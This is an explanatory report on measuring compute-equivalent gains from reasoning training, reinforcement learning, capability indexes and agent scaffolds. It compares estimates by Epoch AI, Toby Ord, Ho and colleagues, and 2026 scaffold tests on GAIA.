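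The results varied between tests without a consistent pattern. CEGs were higher on Mock AIME than on MATH for OpenAI's models, but lower for the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

Some of this variation may come from the shape of the curve. A sigmoid flattens near the top, so small differences between high scores correspond to large differences in compute. In the made-up example, a reasoning model that scored 90% would have a CEG of 56, and one that scored 95% would have a CEG of about 180. Ho and Berg noted that very large CEGs are hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for pre-training runs of that size.

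### Uncertain pairs and missing data

The calculation requires a reasoning model and the base model it came from, but companies rarely disclose the base. Ho and Berg thought GPT-4o was a plausible base for o3, but so was the newer GPT-4.1. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, later wrote that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base. If so, the OpenAI pairs were well chosen. For Anthropic, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic had called Claude 3.7 Sonnet an "upgraded version", which could include changes other than reasoning training.

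Other model families were unusable. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models to fit a curve, Llama had no clear reasoning version, and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek had also partly trained V3, the base of its reasoning model R1, on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already contained some of the enhancement.

The estimates also ignore improvements in pre-training methods. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve is steeper than it would be for compute alone. As Ho and Berg pointed out, a steeper curve makes matching o1 seem to take less compute, so the estimated CEG is too low.

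The last step introduces an error in the opposite direction, because it divides by the base model's actual compute and never uses its score directly. Suppose the base model in the made-up example scores 58%, not 49%, thanks to better pre-training data. A model on the curve would need 2.2 times as much compute to reach that score. The calculation still gives a CEG of 9.2, but reasoning training accounts for only a factor of 4.2. GPT-4o was fairly recent when OpenAI built o1 from it, so it could well have been above the curve. Without more models to fit, it's hard to tell which error is larger.

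About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from matching pairs showed no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, where the task is to guess where a photo was taken, or on a creative writing test. Ho and Berg suspected that reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, so the share of all work with little or no gain is probably above 10%.

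### Better training or longer thinking

Users could switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" on or off, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. They first calculated the CEG of moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, and attributed it to training. They then calculated the CEG at three thinking budgets, divided each by the first figure, and attributed the quotient to longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal in orders of magnitude, so a total CEG of 10 would split into two factors of about 3.2.

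The even split depends on which thinking budgets were tested. Suppose training has a CEG of 3.2 and the total CEG is 5 with a small thinking budget, 10 with a medium one and 20 with a large one. Training's share of the gain then falls from 72% to 50% to 38%, although the model is the same each time. Any error in where Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits relative to the curve also falls entirely on training's part of the gain, because it cancels out when the total CEG is divided by the training CEG to get the gain from thinking.

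Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Part of the gain that Ho and Berg attributed to training therefore came from longer answers.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that most of the gain in such models came from longer reasoning. He used the same Claude data to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.5 Sonnet at equal length. He drew a line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and extended it down to the number of tokens that 3.5 Sonnet used. He attributed the gap between the models at that point to training, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

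| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's comparison handles answer length better than Epoch AI's, but nobody had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 30 times as many tokens. If the model couldn't have used the extra tokens, then all 34 points gained on MATH required the training, and 28 of them also required the longer answers. Counting the training first credits it with 6 points, while counting the tokens first could credit the training with all 34. The split is useful for working out who pays for the gain, but it doesn't measure two independent causes.

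In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) later tested one model at a range of token limits, before and after training. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that already wrote long chains of thought, and trained it further on mathematics problems. During training, they cut off its answers at 8,000 tokens and gave no reward for unfinished ones. The table shows its accuracy on 60 AIME problems.

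| Token limit in the test | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The training appears to have a large CEG at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but its CEG is below 1 at 32,000. Before training, the model ran out of tokens on 95% of the problems at the 8,000 limit, so much of the gain there came from learning to finish in time. Interrupting the untrained model and making it answer raised its GPQA Diamond score by 56 points at a limit of 4,000 tokens. The trained models had lost the ability to benefit from more tokens. Making a version trained at 4,000 tokens keep going didn't improve its AIME score at the 64,000 limit.

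On other tasks, the same kind of training mainly reduced inference compute. At the 64,000-token limit, the model trained at 8,000 tokens scored only 2.2 points lower than the original on GPQA Diamond, with answers less than half as long. On a coding benchmark, it scored 1.0 point lower with answers about a fifth as long. These were small models trained with tight limits, so the reversal on AIME may not occur in leading models. Still, it shows that a CEG for reasoning training means little unless it is reported with the token limits used in training and testing.

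### Ord's exchange rates

Ord's main concern was what would happen as companies used more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had launched o1 with two charts of AIME accuracy, one against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. Each covered about two orders of magnitude of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that training needed twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement, so it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more inference.

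Later models fitted this rate. A chart for o1 and o3 showed accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, although OpenAI hadn't published how much it used.

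To convert this into pre-training compute, Ord used the earlier finding that roughly 1,000 times more inference compute replaces 100 times more training compute. A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute, would require a million times more reinforcement learning compute. At the same rates, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute has a CEG of about 2.2.

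The figure of one million is sensitive to the exchange rate between inference and pre-training compute. With the fifteenfold rate that Jones found in Hex, it falls to about 50,000. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested a rate of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training for most language tasks, which gives anything from 10,000 to 100 million. All of these rates come from systems older than o1.

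Ord's argument about cost is stronger. Early reasoning models took perhaps 1% more training compute than their base models, but their best scores could require 30 times as many tokens per answer. Under the equal-budget rule, a reasoning model with a CEG of 10 and 30 times the tokens per answer breaks even with a compute-optimal model trained on ten times the compute once the reasoning model's answers, counted at their ordinary length, total about as many tokens as its training data. Ord expected further progress to depend on ever more reasoning tokens, which companies would have to pay for at every use.

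### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer answers, but disputes that the added cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach that score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

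One reason for the fall is that long reasoning can become training data. A developer can let a strong model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and fine-tune a smaller model on them. The smaller model gets much of the benefit without having to discover the reasoning itself, and the strong model's inference is needed only once, to produce the training data. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by o3-mini, and Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning that followed took less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training.

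This weakens Ord's claim about the long run more than his claim about the best models available at any time, because anyone who wants the newest capability still pays the high price. The trend may also be slower outside benchmarks, where models trained on another model's reasoning tend to be more brittle, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

Another reply concerns what counts as extra inference, since a longer task takes a model more tokens just as it takes a person more time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes measuring inference cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model does a four-hour job with four times the tokens that its predecessor needed for a one-hour job, that fraction hasn't changed. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but illustrated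 the point with invented data. This reply applies mainly to long agent tasks. It doesn't affect Ord's analysis of the Claude models, because both models answered the same questions.

There is also a dispute about how poorly reinforcement learning really scales. Epoch AI pointed out that Ord had read his slopes off a few points on charts without full labels, and that better methods could make the curve steeper. The best public evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods. They found that the share of problems solved, R, followed

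R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes, such as the order of the training problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached it. Ord's rate therefore applies to OpenAI's methods of 2024 and 2025 and could improve.

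But with a ceiling, a straight line can't continue for six more OOMs. If B is 1, a model gets half its possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. With the same model and problems, returns would eventually be worse than Ord assumed. To do better, developers would have to find harder problems, improve their methods or start from a stronger base model.

### When reinforcement learning takes much of the budget

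Early CEGs looked large for the compute used because reinforcement learning started at such a small scale. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until late 2024. In its example, a company could keep post-training at $2 million, cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million, and get the same performance. Epoch AI thinks this is how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute. The tenfold saving is rough and varies by benchmark. It also depends on treating the CEG as the compute saved at an unchanged score.

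OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute could keep growing at this pace for only about a year before it made up much of total training compute. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

The next table compares the compute used after pre-training with the compute used for pre-training. The figures come from Epoch AI, Khatri and colleagues, an xAI chart that Ord reproduces, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, and the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026).

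| Model | What the figure covers | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Reinforcement learning | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning, early estimate | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Reinforcement learning | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor, 2026) | All post-training | over 100% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor, May 2026) | All of Cursor's own training | about 570% |

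The 20% for DeepSeek-R1 is probably too high. It assumes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the 100,000 GPU-hours reported for its sister model R1-Zero could supply at most about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the chips' full 16-bit speed. Reinforcement learning runs far below that speed. The last figure is based on the newsletter's report that Cursor's own training made up 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute. That training includes some continued pre-training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower.

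At these levels, the one-time compute used for reinforcement learning is too large to leave out of the comparison. Suppose the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10, so the model performs like one with ten times the pre-training compute. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the training compute, that is almost ten times the compute actually used. If it doubles the training compute, that is only five times the compute used, and at Composer 2.5's ratio it would be only 1.5 times.

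Further increases in reasoning training also require larger increases in total compute. By Ord's estimate, the tenfold increase in reasoning training from o1 to o3 may have raised total training compute by only about a tenth. Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. At his exchange rates, that increase would still have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of only about 2.2, so a developer would gain more by putting the extra compute into pre-training.

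The same rates determine which split of a fixed budget gives the best performance. If an OOM of reinforcement learning is worth a third of an OOM of pre-training, the best share for reinforcement learning is a quarter of the budget. If it is worth half an OOM, the best share is a third. It matters whether the budget is measured in FLOP or GPU time, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that it runs at 5–20% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning that takes a quarter of the GPU time uses only about 14% of the FLOP.

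Shen and colleagues found a similar share using a different method in their chess experiments. They fitted a formula in which the score after reinforcement learning depends on the pre-training loss and rises linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, then used it to find the best split at each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. The agreement with Ord's rates may be a coincidence, since the models and tasks are so different.

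Unlike a simple exchange rate, their formula also reflects that models improved faster with reinforcement learning the more data they had seen in pre-training. Tests on a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, likewise reports that lowering the pre-training loss improved the results of reinforcement learning at Cursor. The CEG of reasoning training should therefore grow with the base model, and a figure of 10 measured on GPT-4o needn't apply to a larger or smaller one.

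Cursor's choices suggest that its developers see a limit to what they can gain from a fixed base model. They built Composer 1.5 on the same pre-trained model as its predecessor, with 20 times more reinforcement learning, and coding scores kept rising. They based both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5. But when they announced Composer 2.5, they were already training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

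## Conversions based on capability indexes, late 2025 and 2026

The estimates for reasoning models varied from test to test, partly because each benchmark has its own baseline curve, which flattens near the maximum score. According to Epoch AI, models tend to get nearly everything right on a benchmark within one to three years, which leaves little time to collect scores over a wide range of training compute. Researchers therefore began to combine many benchmarks into one capability index and to convert differences on the index into compute.

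### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that each model has a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

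Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place all the models on one scale. If one model was tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, a third model tested on both shows how much harder the second benchmark is, so the first two can be compared. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer scores. Only differences in capability matter, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

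GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so this steady rise isn't built into the method. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index.

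A single capability score hides specialisation. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Among newer models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails by 164 to 167 on software. Astra would therefore convert to more compute than Fable on the overall scores but less on the software scores.

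### From the index to compute

To relate the index to training compute F, Ho and colleagues used

C = k ln F + b,

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b covers everything else, which they call algorithmic quality. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same data and methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models met this condition, with four models each, and gave an average k of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 units.

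With k fixed, they calculated b for every model that had a compute estimate. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The rest of the 0.55 units a year should come from larger training runs. At the same k, this remainder corresponds to about 4.5 times more compute each year, in line with other estimates of growth in training compute. By this accounting, algorithmic quality contributed 54% of the progress and compute 46%.

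The same k can convert the index difference ΔC between a model and its enhanced version into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of e^(ΔC/k). The last column below shows the CEG for o1 and GPT-4o, which are 0.51 units apart.

| Source of k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | CEG of o1 over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 13 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 17 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× | 21 |
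| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 70 |

The index thus gives o1 a higher CEG than the estimate of about 10 from single benchmarks, but still well within the range of those estimates. The o1 score is for its high reasoning setting, so the gain includes the effect of longer answers. An index averages out some quirks of individual benchmarks but still needs a baseline slope, which in this case is based on twelve models. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 improved so slowly with compute. They were more suspicious of its result but had no strong reason to drop it.

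Across the three families, and allowing for error in the trend of b, the yearly gain could be anything from 1 to 50 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data change the central figure too:

| Method | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6× |
| The same, including models known to be distilled | 5× |
| k from the Llama families, models with the highest b | 9× |
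| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× |
| k from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× (median) |

The two methods that estimate k from all models probably give rates that are too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a single line to models of all dates attributes some of the algorithmic progress to compute. The regression is meant to separate the two, but the data provide little information for doing so because they rose together.

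Epoch AI has since revised how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates that also allows direct comparisons between models. Better uncertainty estimates for capability would improve those for k, but the sixfold rate remains a rough estimate because compute is known for so few model families.

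### What the sixfold rate contains

In the formula, b includes anything that raises a model's score without adding to its recorded training compute, such as a better network design, cleaner data, distillation from a stronger model, reasoning training or longer answers. The sixfold rate is therefore not a CEG for post-training.

The total of 6 a year might still serve as a ceiling on post-training's average contribution to these models' index scores, if pre-training methods never got worse. One could also try to divide out pre-training's share. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found an eight-month halving time for pre-training, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dividing 6 by 2.8 leaves about 2 for post-training, distillation and everything else. But the pre-training rate comes from models of 2012 to 2023 and is based on loss, and because the total ranges from 1 to 50, the remainder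 could be anything from 0.4 to 18.

This ceiling doesn't fully account for scaffolds. Ho and colleagues left out models with specialised scaffolds, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified, because few of them had scores on several benchmarks and because tuning for one test could distort the index. The benchmark results they collected came from various test set-ups. A scaffold can therefore affect b by accident when two models were tested under different conditions, but b doesn't include the gains from the best scaffolds for a given model.

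Developers may also train for the benchmarks they expect to report. To check this, Ho and colleagues compared models' capability on benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with their capability on others. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. But at their average k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, so a bias that is hard to detect on the index could still matter in a CEG.

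Comparing progress with and without reasoning models gives some idea of how much post-training contributes. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have advanced by 14 points a year since o1-preview and o1-mini came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 8-point difference cannot all be credited to reasoning training, because the reasoning models also had newer base models and wrote longer answers, and developers had less reason to put their best work into non-reasoning models.

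The timing of the acceleration is also inconclusive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a 90% acceleration in April 2024, about five months before o1-preview, and describes it as roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found almost the same break, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their detection method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

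### How fast others catch up

The direct comparison in the table of methods measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a capability already reached. Ho and colleagues divided the index into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they fitted a line to the first model and the later ones that set new records for low training compute. The yearly reduction ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold across ten bands. They considered this method less reliable than their main one and used it only as a check.

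Another analyst made it the main method, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights the analyst chose by judgement was 57-fold. Both are far above the threefold rate the analyst had previously believed, which came from work on pre-training alone.

A critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so using these models as a baseline would exaggerate the gains of more efficient ones. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that claim. The critic also objected that estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is very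 sensitive to a few models. The analyst accepted that no particular figure was reliable, and settled on 20-fold with a range from 2 to 200. Both agreed that a threefold rate was too low for catching up.

Such extreme rates can arise when models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless calculation would turn this into a rate of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million. The difference in compute arose because OpenAI and xAI trained their models with different efficiency, not because OpenAI made that much progress in a month.

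Which models to include depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know when a smaller company could reproduce today's best model should include distilled models, since smaller companies can train on the outputs of leading models. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how capability relates to the compute used in a model's own final training run, so they tried to exclude distilled models. They only partly succeeded, because companies often don't disclose distillation. OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a leading model, from GPT-4.5.

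Neither version isolates post-training, as a comparison of two Qwen models shows. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and, with reasoning switched on, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year. But the base versions of the two models were already very close in capability, so most of the tenfold saving had come before any reasoning training. Reasoning then put the smaller model ahead, but used many more tokens per answer. A catch-up rate combines all of this into one gain in training efficiency and omits the extra inference.

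### Gains that grow with scale

The formula works only if the sixfold rate is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms might raise k as well as b, in which case the gain could be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They did not have enough data to test this.

Gundlach and colleagues define the CEG so that it can vary with scale. If an old method with compute C performs as well as a new one with compute C/f(C), then the gain at that scale is f(C). Suppose the loss above its minimum falls as C^−u with the old method and as C^−v with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

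f(C) ∝ C^(1 − u/v).

When the exponents are equal, f is a constant, so a single multiplier describes the improvement. When v is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute, so any one multiplier is correct at only one scale.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew in this way in their experiments, and they put it at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. To estimate progress up to 2023, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and combined them with estimates for other improvements:

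| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with pre-Chinchilla model sizes | 352× |
| Balancing parameters and data as for Chinchilla | 3.7× |
| Other improvements | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and both give larger gains at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together may have given only about a 20-fold gain. Reversing four later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the slope of its loss curve, so scale dependence seems to come from a few large changes rather than every refinement.

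This is a long extrapolation, since the Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters. The result also disagrees with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found from published results that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues controlled their comparison better. The earlier paper covered models much closer in size to those developers use, but compute and methods improve together in published results, which makes a changing exponent hard to detect.

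Small experiments can also miss this kind of improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this is one reason researchers took until 2022 to correct the balance of parameters and data, since the error had mattered little before training runs became huge.

To show how much the yearly rate depends on the baseline, Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with steadily more compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) grows by 63% a year against LSTMs but stays at 2 against ordinary Transformers. The 63% figure assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the CEG against LSTMs by about 2.2, even if nobody invents anything new.

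Gundlach and colleagues did not test reasoning training or scaffolds. If the CEG of such an enhancement were 3 at 10²⁴ FLOP and grew at the same rate, it would be 6.6 at 10²⁵ and about 15 at 10²⁶. A forecaster who multiplied every model's compute by 3 would then underestimate the effective compute of the largest models by a factor of about 5. If the enhancement instead mainly made up for the weaknesses of small models, the forecaster would overestimate the effective compute of the largest models.

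*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what this means for forecasts with an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have a limited effect until the developer built up more compute, whereas a model with a single multiplier would predict an immediate full benefit.

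### Undisclosed training compute

All these conversions depend on training compute figures, which companies seldom publish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that such data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Outside researchers have to estimate the figures, and in December 2026 Kaplan said that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

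Yearly rates and CEGs depend on ratios, so an error that affects every model equally doesn't change them, but an error that grows over time does. Suppose the public estimates were right for the leading models of one year but twice too high for those of two years later. If the estimates showed compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the true growth would be only 3.2-fold. In the calculation by Ho and colleagues, algorithmic progress would then rise from 6-fold to about 8-fold a year, and its share of the total from 54% to 65%. That would bring their accounting closer to Kaplan's statement, but he was talking about Claude models, and his statement doesn't show whether estimates for other companies were also too high or whether the error grew.

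An error in a compute estimate can make a CEG too high or too low, depending on which model the estimate is for. If the estimate for the base model is twice the true figure and the baseline curve is right, the CEG is half its true value. If the estimate for a large model on the baseline curve is too high, the curve looks flatter than it is and the CEG is too high.

According to oaoage, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the index, GPT-4.5 scores 137, and o1 scores 142.5. If the 10-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came entirely from R times more pre-training compute, then the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 corresponds to a CEG of R^1.55. OpenAI has not published R.

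| Assumed compute of GPT-4.5 relative to GPT-4o | CEG of o1 |
|---|---|
| 5× | 12 |
| 10× | 35 |
| 20× | about 100 |

Doubling the assumed ratio nearly triples the CEG. If GPT-4.5 also benefited from better methods, the extra compute accounted for fewer than 10 points, and the CEG should be even higher.

Kaplan's figures do help separate the effect of pre-training from that of later steps. GPT-4o and o1 scored differently despite equal losses. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 12 points less.

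Matching models by loss therefore comes closer to isolating post-training than a trend in b does. The control is imperfect because developers can shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test, and a longer answer still counts towards the index score. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends between companies but not individual values. A developer that knows the loss, index score and training compute of all its own models could make the conversion without guessing these values. Anthropic has said it intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

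## Controlled tests of scaffolds and token budgets, 2026

Capability indexes mostly leave out specialised scaffolds, so measuring what a scaffold adds still requires running the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds. Several groups did this in 2026, but they reported the results in percentage points, tokens, dollars or hours of human work rather than as compute-equivalent gains (CEGs).

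### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts per question and the models' reasoning modes switched off. Starace registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting data.

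The baseline was the simple ReAct loop. In a second scaffold, called "plan and review" in the table below, the model serves as a planner that lists the next steps, an actor that carries them out with tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, "plan first", the model writes one plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions (Level 2), excluding runs ended by a software fault.

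| Model | ReAct | Plan and review | Plan first | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs that ended early because of a fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software kit did not recognise, which ended 314 runs, all of them Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong cuts the gap for Opus to 14 points. Leaving them out seems fairer, since the fault had nothing to do with planning, but it may overstate the planning scaffolds' accuracy. This is because the fault affected runs long enough for the software to have dropped earlier steps from the context,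 and those runs were probably on harder questions. If Opus had solved the 43 lost plan-and-review runs at its ReAct rate of 56%, the gap would be about 23 points.

ReAct also had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect the combined effect of planning and different tools. Only the two planning scaffolds allow a clean comparison of structure, and Opus's scores with them differ by about 1 point.

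Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The prediction held within the Claude family on the easier questions (Level 1), where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap. Starace gives two explanations, but the data don't show which is right. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or strong models may have had too little room to improve on the easier questions.

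The difference in tools weakens this result too, since much of Opus's large gain over ReAct may come from the search tool. Between the two planning scaffolds, Level 2 scores differ by 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini and less than 5 for the other three models. By this comparison, Haiku, the weakest model, depended most on the scaffold, as predicted, but this is partly because it scored lower when it planned first than it did with plain ReAct.

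The gains did not come from longer outputs. Averaged over the five models, ReAct produced about 4,800 output tokens per attempt at Level 2, compared with 3,100 for plan and review and 2,900 for plan first. ReAct also called tools about three times as often as plan first.

### What 28 points would convert to

Converting the gain for Opus requires a baseline curve showing how many points ReAct agents gain on GAIA per order of magnitude of pre-training compute. No such curve exists, so the slopes below are assumptions and the results only illustrate the calculation.

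| Gain for Opus at Level 2 | CEG at 10 points per OOM | CEG at 20 points per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 28 points (faulty runs left out) | about 630 | about 25 |
| 14 points (faulty runs counted as wrong) | 25 | 5 |
| 1.3 points (the two planning scaffolds compared) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

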